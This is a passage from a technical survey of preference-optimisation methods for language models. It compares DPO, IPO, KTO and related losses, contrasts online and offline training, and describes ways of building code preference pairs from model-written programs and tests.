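When averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss on the true labels, so it restores the margin of 22 in the example. But it has no minimum on a pair with only one label. Its gradient never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 here, so it keeps widening the margin long after DPO has nearly stopped. It suits datasets where the label noise is spread across many similar pairs, and is risky when the network can fit each pair separately. Both methods require an estimate of ε and assume that errors are random.

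### Which differences survive tuning

Many of these losses beat DPO in the papers that introduced them, but their advantage often disappeared in the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski's team mentioned earlier. That study used 651 GPU-days to compare eight losses and treated them equally, except that it ran SimPO with only one learning rate on Llama 3.1 8B.

On Reddit summaries, models trained with seven of the eight tuned losses beat the reference summaries in 90.2% to 92.6% of comparisons, and the model trained with the eighth did so in 87.2%. The fine-tuned starting model won 35.6%. On general instructions, the best loss depended on the model and the test. ORPO did best overall on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored highest on Arena-Hard, and IPO had the highest length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.

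Whether a loss compares the two responses or scores each separately mattered more. On Mistral, all four losses that compare responses beat all four that score them separately on every measure. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this split gave a larger gap than any of the other 69 ways of choosing four of the eight losses. The gap was unclear on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and in mathematics it appeared with 14 billion parameters but not with 7 billion. The researchers suggest that separate scoring uses some of a model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt, which doesn't help to rank them. Smaller models may lack the capacity to benefit from either kind of loss, while easy tasks leave enough capacity for both ranking responses and shifting their scores.

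Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave 17 algorithms equal tuning budgets, trying three values for each of three settings. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a 7-billion-parameter one judged its answers against those of the fine-tuned starting model:

| Loss | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
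| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

These gaps are larger but are weaker evidence about the losses. The DPO implementation used new preferences collected during training, which could account for some of its lead. Each figure is also based on only 200 prompts and a judge that was right about 70% of the time.

Li compared 20 variants, none of which significantly beat DPO, but didn't tune each loss, so the comparison is often less informative than it looks. SimPO came last on GSM8K, with 38.2% against 49.8% for DPO, but it ran with β = 0.1, below every value that Gorbatovski's team found best for it. On the 7-billion-parameter model in Li's comparison, SimPO came first with 85.8%. The lack of significant winners also doesn't show that the losses are equal. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, but five runs per loss were too few for a gain of that size to be significant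 after correction for 19 comparisons.

The choice of hyperparameters can matter more than the choice of loss. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, finds that DPO's results depend strongly on the learning rate and β, and that the settings with the lowest validation loss are often not the ones that do best on benchmarks. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports two runs on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. They ended with nearly the same validation loss, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores differed by about 14 points. A margin of 10 with β = 0.01 and a margin of 5 with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.644, even though the first policy has moved much further from the reference.

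Some losses may still be easier to tune than others. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* found that DPO, its length-normalised version and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings but got worse in different ways as the settings moved away from those. For a developer who can do only a few training runs, ease of tuning may be a better reason to choose a loss than its best score.

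## Fixed datasets, fresh samples and reinforcement learning

Tuning a loss can't supply information that the dataset lacks. DPO, IPO and KTO directly adjust only the model's probabilities for responses in the dataset, and its other outputs change only as a side effect. Reinforcement learning instead scores responses sampled from the current policy. An intermediate approach keeps the preference loss but regularly replaces the data with new samples from the policy.

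### What a fixed dataset leaves undecided

An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives an example with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference model gives each response equal probability, but the dataset only compares y₁ with y₂. The IPO loss then depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂). Every policy with the right ratio minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives y₃, so there are infinitely many solutions.

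Suppose everyone prefers y₁ to y₂ and τ = 0.5. The target margin is 1, which makes y₁ about 2.7 times as likely as y₂. All five policies below have that ratio and the same loss:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never chooses y₃ | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Nearly always chooses y₃ | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Reached by gradient descent from the reference model | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| Best policy if y₃ always loses to the others | 63% | 23% | 14% |
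| Best policy if y₃ always beats the others | 33% | 12% | 55% |

We can't tell from the data whether the fourth or the fifth policy is right. Gradient descent stops at the third because, as in the bandit experiments, training never changes the logit of a response that is missing from the data. In a language model the responses share parameters, so training can push y₃ up or down, as in the earlier cases of likelihood displacement.

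DPO has the same gap, and no finite dataset can cover every response that a language model might produce. In reinforcement learning, y₃ gets a score as soon as the policy starts to produce it. The score may be wrong, since y₃ isn't in the reward model's training data either, but the policy still gets some signal.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show how poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed. Their coefficient C measures how badly the sampled responses represent the variation that matters under the best policy. It is 1 when the sampling policy is the best one, and it can grow exponentially with the distance between the two policies. In the worst case, any method that learns from n comparisons of the starting model's responses has an error of at least about √(C/n), so reaching an error of ε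 takes at least about C/ε² comparisons.

DPO on fresh samples needs only about C log(1/ε) comparisons to reach an error of ε, because each round brings the policy closer to the target and makes the next batch more informative. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes 2.3C comparisons instead of 100C. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simple kind of policy that can represent the optimum, and batches above a size set by C. The saving applies only while coverage is the main limit on accuracy, since fresh samples don't remove label noise.

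### One round of iterated DPO

The middle course is called iterated DPO, or online DPO when the samples are refreshed at every update. On mathematics problems with known answers, one round might go like this:

1. Sample eight solutions to each problem from the current policy.
2. Compare each final answer with the known one.
3. Pick a correct solution at random as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Skip the problem if all eight are correct or all eight are wrong.
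4. Train on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
5. Keep the original reference model or replace it with the new policy, then start again.

For open-ended requests, a reward model can score the samples, and the highest and lowest scorers become the pair.

The number of usable pairs changes as the policy improves. A problem that the policy solves 25% of the time yields a usable pair in 90% of rounds, but this falls to 57% once the policy solves it 90% of the time. Problems that the policy almost never solves yield hardly any pairs.

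The choice of reference model in step 5 changes the target policy. Suppose each round reaches its optimum exactly. With the original reference model, every round has the same target, proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and new data only help to estimate it. If the reference is reset to the current policy, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), up to normalisation. After k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, one round at β = 2 gives the better response a probability of 62%. Four rounds with resets raise it to 88%, the same as a single round at β = 0.5.

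Sampling from the current policy can also miss good responses that the policy rarely produces. If a good response has a probability of 0.1%, eight samples will include it less than 1% of the time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a policy can stop producing a promising kind of response after it loses a few comparisons by chance. They add a bonus to online DPO for pairs unlike those already compared. In a simplified version with one feature, the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√(1 + n) after n similar comparisons, so it falls to about a tenth of its initial size after 99. They report consistent gains over other exploration methods.

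### Experiments from 2024

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest early test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss throughout and changed only the samples, training policies with 770 million parameters on four tasks. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled the original pairs in place of human judges. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For the online policies, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label fresh samples, so both approaches started from the same information about preferences.

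At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. It appeared even though the team tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs. However, earlier work had tuned that setting extensively on summarisation.

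The researchers then tested several explanations. They saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. This policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, but on most tasks it did little better than ordinary offline policies. They also tried using better responses, but when both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

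The usefulness of a comparison seems to depend on whether the policy is currently likely to produce the text being compared. A model learns little from a comparison of two excellent responses if it would write neither. The offline policies wrote worse responses than the online ones, even though they were better at telling which response in the original dataset was preferred, with 60% to 70% accuracy against about 50% or less.

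This explanation doesn't fit every case. The shuffled data nearly closed the gap on one of the four tasks, conversations from Chatbot Arena, and also when the researchers replaced IPO with supervised training on the preferred response. With larger policies, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed on two of three tasks, but the gap between online and ordinary offline training closed more slowly.

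Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when fresh samples are worth having. They made up tasks in which the reward depended only on a response's length, so they could measure success exactly. In one, the shortest response was best, although the starting model rarely wrote short ones. A harder version also used a dataset made up mostly of artificially shortened responses, which the starting model was unlikely to write. The best possible length in both was zero:

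| Method | Final length, ordinary data | Hours | Final length, skewed data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 0.12 |
| DPO on fresh samples | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 4.8 | 15.8 | 7.3 |

Fresh samples made DPO faster in the first case and better in the second, though the offline result of 11.8 varied widely between runs. In a third task, the best length was 203, the average in the data, and the methods performed about equally well. Fresh samples are therefore most useful when the starting model seldom gives good responses. The running times make online training look somewhat better than it is, because a reward model provided the labels with almost no effort.

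Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the comparison at a more realistic scale. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets. PPO came out 0.7 points ahead on average, and the paper concludes that it outperforms DPO. But that average includes programming tests, and without them the lead is only 0.2 points:

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
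|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |

Much of PPO's advantage over DPO comes from individual datasets. Its lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly ahead on average. Most of PPO's gain in reasoning comes from Nectar. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Averaged over the five skills in the table, DPO scored 64.0 after training on UltraFeedback and 56.4 after training on Chatbot Arena.

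### What later studies changed

In 2024, researchers usually asked whether DPO could match reinforcement learning. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the choice of algorithm separately from the age of the samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Setting s = 1 gives fully online training, while offline training never refreshes the generator. They also ran GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

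The mathematics runs used known answers, and the instruction-following runs used a reward model. The first two columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the others give scores from GPT-4o as judge:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
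| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO scored similarly on every test, and both scored well above offline DPO. Much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO may therefore come from fresh samples rather than the algorithm. The samples didn't have to be perfectly fresh. In mathematics, refreshing only every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as any other setting. Training with the same interval was too unstable for instruction-following, where 32 updates covered every prompt once.

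Offline DPO achieved more than half of the total gain on Math500, but only about a quarter of it on AlpacaEval 2. Lanchantin's team also tried adding the likelihood term described earlier as a remedy for displacement. It did not help, they explain, because the preferred responses had lost little probability in these runs.

Fresh samples don't correct a poor reward. After online training with the reward model alone, the policy's score on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its responses also tended to get longer, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Training on both kinds of task together raised both scores above their starting values, to 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2. All these results come from one starting model, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for others.

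There is good reason to expect that it won't. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice…?*, trained three models for two rounds of DPO. In each round they used either the responses in UltraFeedback, which other models had written, or fresh samples from the model itself. The same preference model labelled both. These are the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned only | Phi-2 |
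|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, fixed data | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, fresh samples | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed data, then fixed data | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed data, then fresh samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama 3 gained more from its own samples throughout, and reached 44.5 after two rounds of them. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, and later from its own. Phi-2 barely improved with fixed data and got worse with fresh samples, except in a second round that followed a first round of fresh samples.

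Sun and colleagues describe two stages of training, in which a model first needs varied responses and later needs high-quality ones. Its own samples are high-quality only once it is good enough. This fits the theory of coverage, because when a weak model's samples are all poor in similar ways, comparing them reveals little about what a good response looks like. Kim's result also requires a larger batch the further the starting model is from the best policy. But the experiment covered only three models, which differ in much besides their starting quality, so it can't show exactly when a developer should switch.

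### The case for a fixed dataset

Offline training saves on labels as well as computation, and labels can cost more. An online run of 1,000 updates with 64 pairs each would need 64,000 new judgements. At a dollar or more per human judgement, each setting a developer tried would cost at least $64,000, whereas a fixed dataset costs the same however many runs use it. Online training therefore nearly always takes its labels from a reward model, another language model or an automatic check, and inherits their errors.

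A fixed dataset makes experiments easier to repeat. Two runs with different values of β train on the same pairs, while two online runs soon diverge and train on different text. Developers can also inspect the data before training, remove bad pairs and share the rest.

Online training can also be less stable. In the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, responses sometimes became very short, especially when the reference model stayed fixed and training was fast. Resetting the reference model reduced this risk, even though resets weaken the KL penalty in theory. The team also saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, and made this less common by changing an optimiser setting. The variety of the policy's next-token choices fell sharply during online training on mathematics, and attempts to prevent this had mixed success.

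Some methods use fresh samples while keeping most of the convenience of a fixed dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of the model's own responses before training and mixing it with existing data. Refreshing the samples only occasionally allows many machines to generate text in parallel while training continues. Kim and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, carefully selecting the comparisons before training can remove the dependence on coverage with only two rounds of data collection.

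### Preference losses in recent training recipes

Developers of open models now often use DPO as one stage in a longer training process. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 Think, released in November 2025, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that mostly used tasks with checkable answers. The preferred responses for DPO came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. Responses were labelled by which model wrote them, so no judge had to compare the two.

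The institute reported that DPO on these pairs improved Olmo even though neither response came from Olmo itself, which seems to go against the evidence for fresh samples. More supervised training on the preferred responses alone made the model worse, so it evidently learned something from the contrast between a strong and a weak response that it didn't learn from imitation. Reinforcement learning then provided fresh samples, and it worked better from the DPO model than from the fine-tuned one. Running DPO first also makes practical sense, because it took hours while reinforcement learning took weeks.

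Some of the preference pairs for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model from July 2025, came from the same two Qwen models. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with Anchored Preference Optimization, a close relative of DPO, and used no reinforcement learning. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta used light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, and finally light DPO to correct remaining problems with response quality.

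Other developers have trained models without preference losses. DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, basing rewards on checkable answers for reasoning tasks and on reward models for general requests.

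## How a model's own programs become training data

Programs can supply preference data without human judges, because a computer can run them and check the results. A developer samples programs from a model, tests them, and trains the same model on which ones passed or failed.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, used a simple version of this pipeline. They collected problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and sampled eight programs per problem. Each test pairs an input with its correct output, and a program passed only if it gave the correct output on every test. For each problem, they picked one passing and one failing program at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs.

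Suppose the problem is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400. With three tests, eight samples might turn out like this:

| Number of programs | Rule in the program | 2023 is not a leap year | 2000 is a leap year | 1900 is not a leap year | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full rule | Correct | Correct | Correct | Pass |
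| 3 | Divisible by 4 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Fail |
| 1 | Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Fail |
| 1 | None, because of a syntax error | No output | No output | No output | Fail |

DPO and IPO need pairs of one passing and one failing program, so this problem has 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs. KTO can use all eight programs separately, three labelled good and five labelled bad. If the whole dataset had this balance, the weighting rule from the KTO paper would put λ_D between about 1.7 and 2.5, with λ_U at 1.

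The pass/fail label treats a program that misses one test like a program that doesn't run at all. Some reinforcement learning methods use finer scores, such as −0.3 for a failed test, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a compile error. Miao and colleagues argue that DPO can learn finer distinctions from pass/fail pairs alone. As evidence, they show two examples in which DPO's implicit reward separates two failing programs, by 1.05 in the first and 0.74 in the second. But the two programs in the second example return the same output for every input, so that gap can't measure how close each is to being correct. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using numerical scores as weights, so that extreme scores count for more.

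Miao's team also tested whether the programs should come from the model itself, by training two models on each other's data. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 70.7% to 73.2% with its own programs but fell to 69.5% with CodeQwen's. CodeQwen1.5 7B rose from 77.4% to 82.9% with its own programs and to 79.9% with DeepSeek-Coder's. For each model, the scores from the two kinds of data differ by only five or six problems.

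### Problems that yield no pair

When all eight programs pass or all eight fail, DPO and IPO get nothing from the problem. If each program independently passes with probability p, the chance of a usable pair from k samples is 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Chance that one program passes | All eight fail | All eight pass | Usable pair from 8 samples | Usable pair from 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% | 28% |
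| 5% | 66% | 0% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% | 100% |
| 95% | 0% | 66% | 34% | 81% |

More samples help, but the hardest problems remain mostly unusable.

The loss can be large in practice. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled eight programs per problem and kept at most one passing and one failing program. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, this produced 6,573 programs from 5,018 problems. If every problem supplied at least one program, only 1,555 problems, or 31%, supplied both kinds. The sampling temperature of 0.4 probably contributed, since a low temperature makes the samples more alike. The model also had to fill in an outline of functions, which left it less room to vary.

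KTO can use problems whose sampled programs all passed or all failed, which DPO has to discard. However, easy problems then supply mostly good labels and hard problems mostly bad ones. In experiments by Jung's team, this mismatch between prompts made the model perform worse than it did before KTO training. When every sample for a problem fails, KTO lowers the probability of all those programs but has no passing program to indicate where that probability should go.

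### DPO and IPO when verdicts are certain

A passing program beats a failing one every time, whereas a person may prefer one answer to another only 70% of the time. The effect of this difference on each loss is easy to calculate if we assume a single problem with correct, repeatable tests. We also assume that the reference model passes with probability p and supplies the training programs, that the data cover every program it can write, and that the policy can set each program's probability separately.

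Under these assumptions every preference is unanimous, so DPO has no finite optimum, and the policy's chance of passing approaches 100% whatever the value of β. The original KL-penalised objective does have a finite optimum when the reward is 0 or 1.

For IPO, the reward is a program's win rate, here against opponents from the reference model, as in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. Count two programs with the same verdict as a tie, worth half a win. A passing program beats the share 1 − p of opponents that fail and ties with the share p that pass. A failing program ties with the opponents that fail and loses to the rest:

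win rate of a passing program = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

win rate of a failing program = (1 − p)/2

The difference is ½, whatever p is. IPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(win rate/τ) and rescales, so the odds of passing become

p/(1 − p) × exp( 1/(2τ) )

With p = 0.2, the odds of passing start at 0.25. They rise to 0.68 at τ = 0.5, a pass rate of 40%, and to 37 at τ = 0.1, a pass rate of 97%. The same formula applies to a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, with a KL penalty of strength 2τ. IPO therefore reproduces ordinary reinforcement learning on test results, which DPO can't do at any β.

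| Reference model's pass rate | IPO's optimum at τ = 0.5 | IPO's optimum at τ = 0.1 | DPO's limit at any β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 60% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% | 100% |

Discarding the ties doesn't change IPO's optimum, provided that pass/fail pairs link all the programs. Each pair has a target margin of 1/(2τ), and the policy can meet every target by giving all passing programs the same log-ratio and all failing programs one that is lower by that margin. A real dataset with one pair per problem fixes only one ratio per problem and leaves the other programs undetermined.

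The result also concerns the total probability of passing, not the ranking of any two programs. A result by Chen and colleagues implies that, at τ = 0.1, a passing program stays less likely than a failing one if its log-probability under the reference model was lower by more than the target margin of 5. Gaps of that size are common when one program is much longer than the other.

### KTO and its reference point

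Suppose a model's programs initially pass with probability p, and KTO training succeeds completely, moving all probability onto the passing programs in their original proportions. Each passing program becomes 1/p times as likely, so its log-ratio is log(1/p). KTO's reference point z₀, the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, is also log(1/p), because the policy now writes only passing programs. The two cancel, so with λ_D = 1 the value of a passing program is σ(0) = 0.5, which is half its maximum and the same as at the start.

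The next table follows the policy towards that point with p = 0.2, β = 0.1 and both weights at 1. The last column sets z₀ to zero:

| Policy's pass rate | Log-ratio of a passing program | Exact z₀ | Value of a passing program, exact z₀ | Value of a passing program, z₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.517 | 0.523 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.514 | 0.535 |
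| 100% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.500 | 0.540 |

With the exact z₀, the value of a passing program rises and then falls back. The rest of the improvement in the loss comes from failing programs, whose value rises from 0.5 to 1 as their probability approaches zero.

No gradient passes through z₀, so the fall in value doesn't push the policy back. A passing program whose log-ratio equals z₀ gets the largest possible weight, 0.25. If the data contain every passing program in its original proportion, these upward pushes cancel, because the policy can't raise the probability of all of them at once. If the data contain only a few sampled programs, the pushes don't cancel, and KTO keeps raising the probability of those programs while lowering the probability of equally correct ones that the developer never sampled.

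Real training uses the batch estimate of z₀, which pairs each prompt with a program written for another problem. The log-ratio of a sorting function given as an answer to the leap-year problem has no fixed connection to log(1/p). If training makes such mismatched programs less likely or leaves their likelihood unchanged, the estimate is zero and the last column applies. If training has made Python code more likely in general and the mismatched programs have an average log-ratio of 4, the value of a passing program at the end is σ(0.1 × (1.61 − 4)) = 0.44.

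The estimate is also the same for every problem in the batch, whereas the exact z₀ at complete success would be 0.11 for a problem with p = 0.9 and 4.6 for one with p = 0.01. At β = 0.1, errors in the estimate have little effect on the updates in the 20% example, where the weight on a passing program at complete success is 0.250 with the exact z₀, 0.248 with an estimate of zero and 0.246 with an estimate of 4.

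### Weak tests and faulty tests

These calculations assume the tests are right. Without the test for 1900, the divisible-by-4 program would pass. If a model writes the tests and mistakenly expects 1900 to be a leap year, that program passes and the correct one fails, which reverses the label.

How much an error matters depends on how often the model is right. The next table takes each kind of error alone, at a rate of 10%:

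| Share of programs that are correct | Wrong programs among the passes, if weak tests pass 10% of wrong programs | Correct programs among the failures, if faulty tests fail 10% of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 29% | 2% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 47% |

Weak tests do the most harm on hard problems, where the few programs that pass are usually wrong, while faulty tests do the most harm on easy problems. Neither kind of error is random, so corrections that assume randomly flipped labels don't fit well. A weak test passes programs with the same kind of mistake each time, and training then reinforces that mistake.

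Nechnech and colleagues found signs of weak tests in two standard collections of programming problems, TACO and APPS. They broke programs into functions and had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write tests for each function. In one scheduling problem, a program passed the official tests even though one of its functions omitted a necessary term and returned too small an answer on some inputs. In DeepSeek-Coder's training data, they counted 1,428 cases of a function failing its own tests inside a program that passed the official tests. Some may be false alarms, because the model may have written incorrect tests and a program may never give its function the inputs that break it.

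To check the function tests, the researchers made small changes to correct functions, such as flipping a comparison. The tests rejected 92.6% of the 27,958 altered versions. A language model is a poor substitute for running the code. When asked whether functions would pass, GPT-5.4 mini correctly predicted the result for 94.1% of those that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed.

Producing tests also takes a lot of processor time. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, writing the function tests took 43 hours, compared with 11 hours for sampling eight programs per problem. Many problems have no trustworthy tests, so researchers have tried labelling programs with model-generated tests or without expected outputs.

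### DSTC: choosing a program and a test together

In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model using only programs and tests it had written itself. They had reason to distrust such tests, because in a public dataset built from StarCoder2's own programs and tests, only 48% of the responses were correct according to tests from a much larger model.

Suppose a model writes four leap-year programs and four tests, and the last test is wrong:

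| Program | 2023 is not a leap year | 2000 is a leap year | 1900 is not a leap year | 2022 is a leap year (wrong test) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| Divisible by 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| Always answers "leap year" | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 |
| Programs that pass | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

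If a program had to pass every test, all four would fail and the problem would yield no pair. DSTC instead runs every program on every test and makes four choices:

1. The preferred program is the one that passes the most tests, here the full rule.
2. The preferred test is the hardest one that this program passes, here the test for 1900.
3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails. The first two tests tie, so take the test for 2023.
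4. The rejected program is the weakest one that fails that test, here the program that always answers "leap year".

DSTC then joins each program to its test with a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the test. This statement is true in the preferred response and false in the rejected one, so the label is right about the combined text even when the test is wrong. The label doesn't guarantee a correct program, because a program and a test can share a mistake. If the model treated every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, its preferred program and its hardest test might both wrongly count 1900 as one.

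To measure the quality of the pairs, Liu and colleagues judged StarCoder2-15B's programs with tests from the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They report how often the preferred program was correct, how often the rejected one was, and how often only the preferred one was. The other three columns below follow from those figures:

| Selection | Only the preferred program correct | Both correct | Neither correct | Only the rejected program correct |
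|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.2% | 18.9% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| DSTC | 36.9% | 15.0% | 46.4% | 1.7% |

DSTC removes more than half of the reversed pairs, but both programs are still wrong in nearly half of its pairs. The model can learn from such a pair if one program is closer to correct, but the pair also trains it to prefer a wrong answer.

DPO with DSTC raised StarCoder2-15B from 72.0% to 74.4% on HumanEval and from 62.2% to 66.5% on HumanEval+. DPO with ordinary selection scored 70.1% and 62.2%. On MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems, ordinary selection scored slightly higher, 76.9% against 76.4%. DSTC's HumanEval score fell to 72.0% without the joined tests and to 71.3% without the four-step selection. The 2.4-point gain on HumanEval is only four problems, so these results support the method weakly, and the better pairs in the table are stronger evidence.

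### CodeDPO: ranking programs and tests by each other

DSTC's first step counts every test equally, including wrong ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, give more weight to tests that good programs pass, and rate programs as good if they pass such tests. The circularity resembles PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page by the ranks of the pages that link to it. Every program and test starts with a score of 1, and each round applies two updates:

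new program score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (sum of the old scores of the tests it passes)

new test score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (sum of the old scores of the programs that pass it)

The constant d controls how fast the scores move. With d = 0.5, the four leap-year programs score as follows:

| Program | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 1 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
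| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Divisible by 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| Always answers "leap year" | 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

The scores grow with each round, but only their order matters. After one round the three wrong programs tie, as they would if we simply counted passes. After two rounds the last program scores below the other two, because one of its two passes came from the wrong test, which no other program passed.

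A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues also discard pairs whose scores are nearly equal. However, the method gives less weight to a demanding test than to an easy one. After two rounds, the correct test for 1900 scores 2.5, while the tests for 2023 and 2000 score 3.5. The method also depends on the programs and tests making different errors. When one model writes both, a shared misunderstanding can give wrong programs and wrong tests high scores.

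The CodeDPO team generated 15 programs and 15 tests per problem and ran ten rounds with d = 0.85. To check the ranking, they compared it with the results of HumanEval's official tests, where a rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. They then trained models on pairs selected in different ways. The last two columns give HumanEval scores:

| How the pairs were selected | Rank correlation | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | MagiCoder-S-DS 6.7B |
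|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 31.5% | 73.2% |
| At random | | 21.3% | |
| By whether a program passes every test | 0.61 | 34.8% | 76.2% |
| By the number of tests passed | 0.77 | 37.2% | 78.7% |
| By mutual ranking | 0.86 | 42.1% | 83.5% |

Better rankings were associated with better models, and random labels made the models much worse. Sampling fewer programs made the ranking worse, with a correlation of 0.74 for five programs, but sampling 50 was no better than sampling 15.

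DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote all the programs in CodeDPO's dataset, including those used to train other models, although the paper describes the data as self-generated. Some of the gain therefore comes from imitating a stronger model. The 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 39.0% with supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked programs alone. CodeDPO's loss also includes a supervised term on the preferred program, so its results don't isolate the effect of the preference pairs. Building the dataset of 114,000 pairs cost only about $80.

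### Consensus without expected outputs

Writing a test input is easier than working out the correct output. Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026) therefore used only test inputs in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*. They sampled 15 programs per problem from the model to be trained, ran them on the inputs, and treated agreement between the outputs as a sign of correctness.

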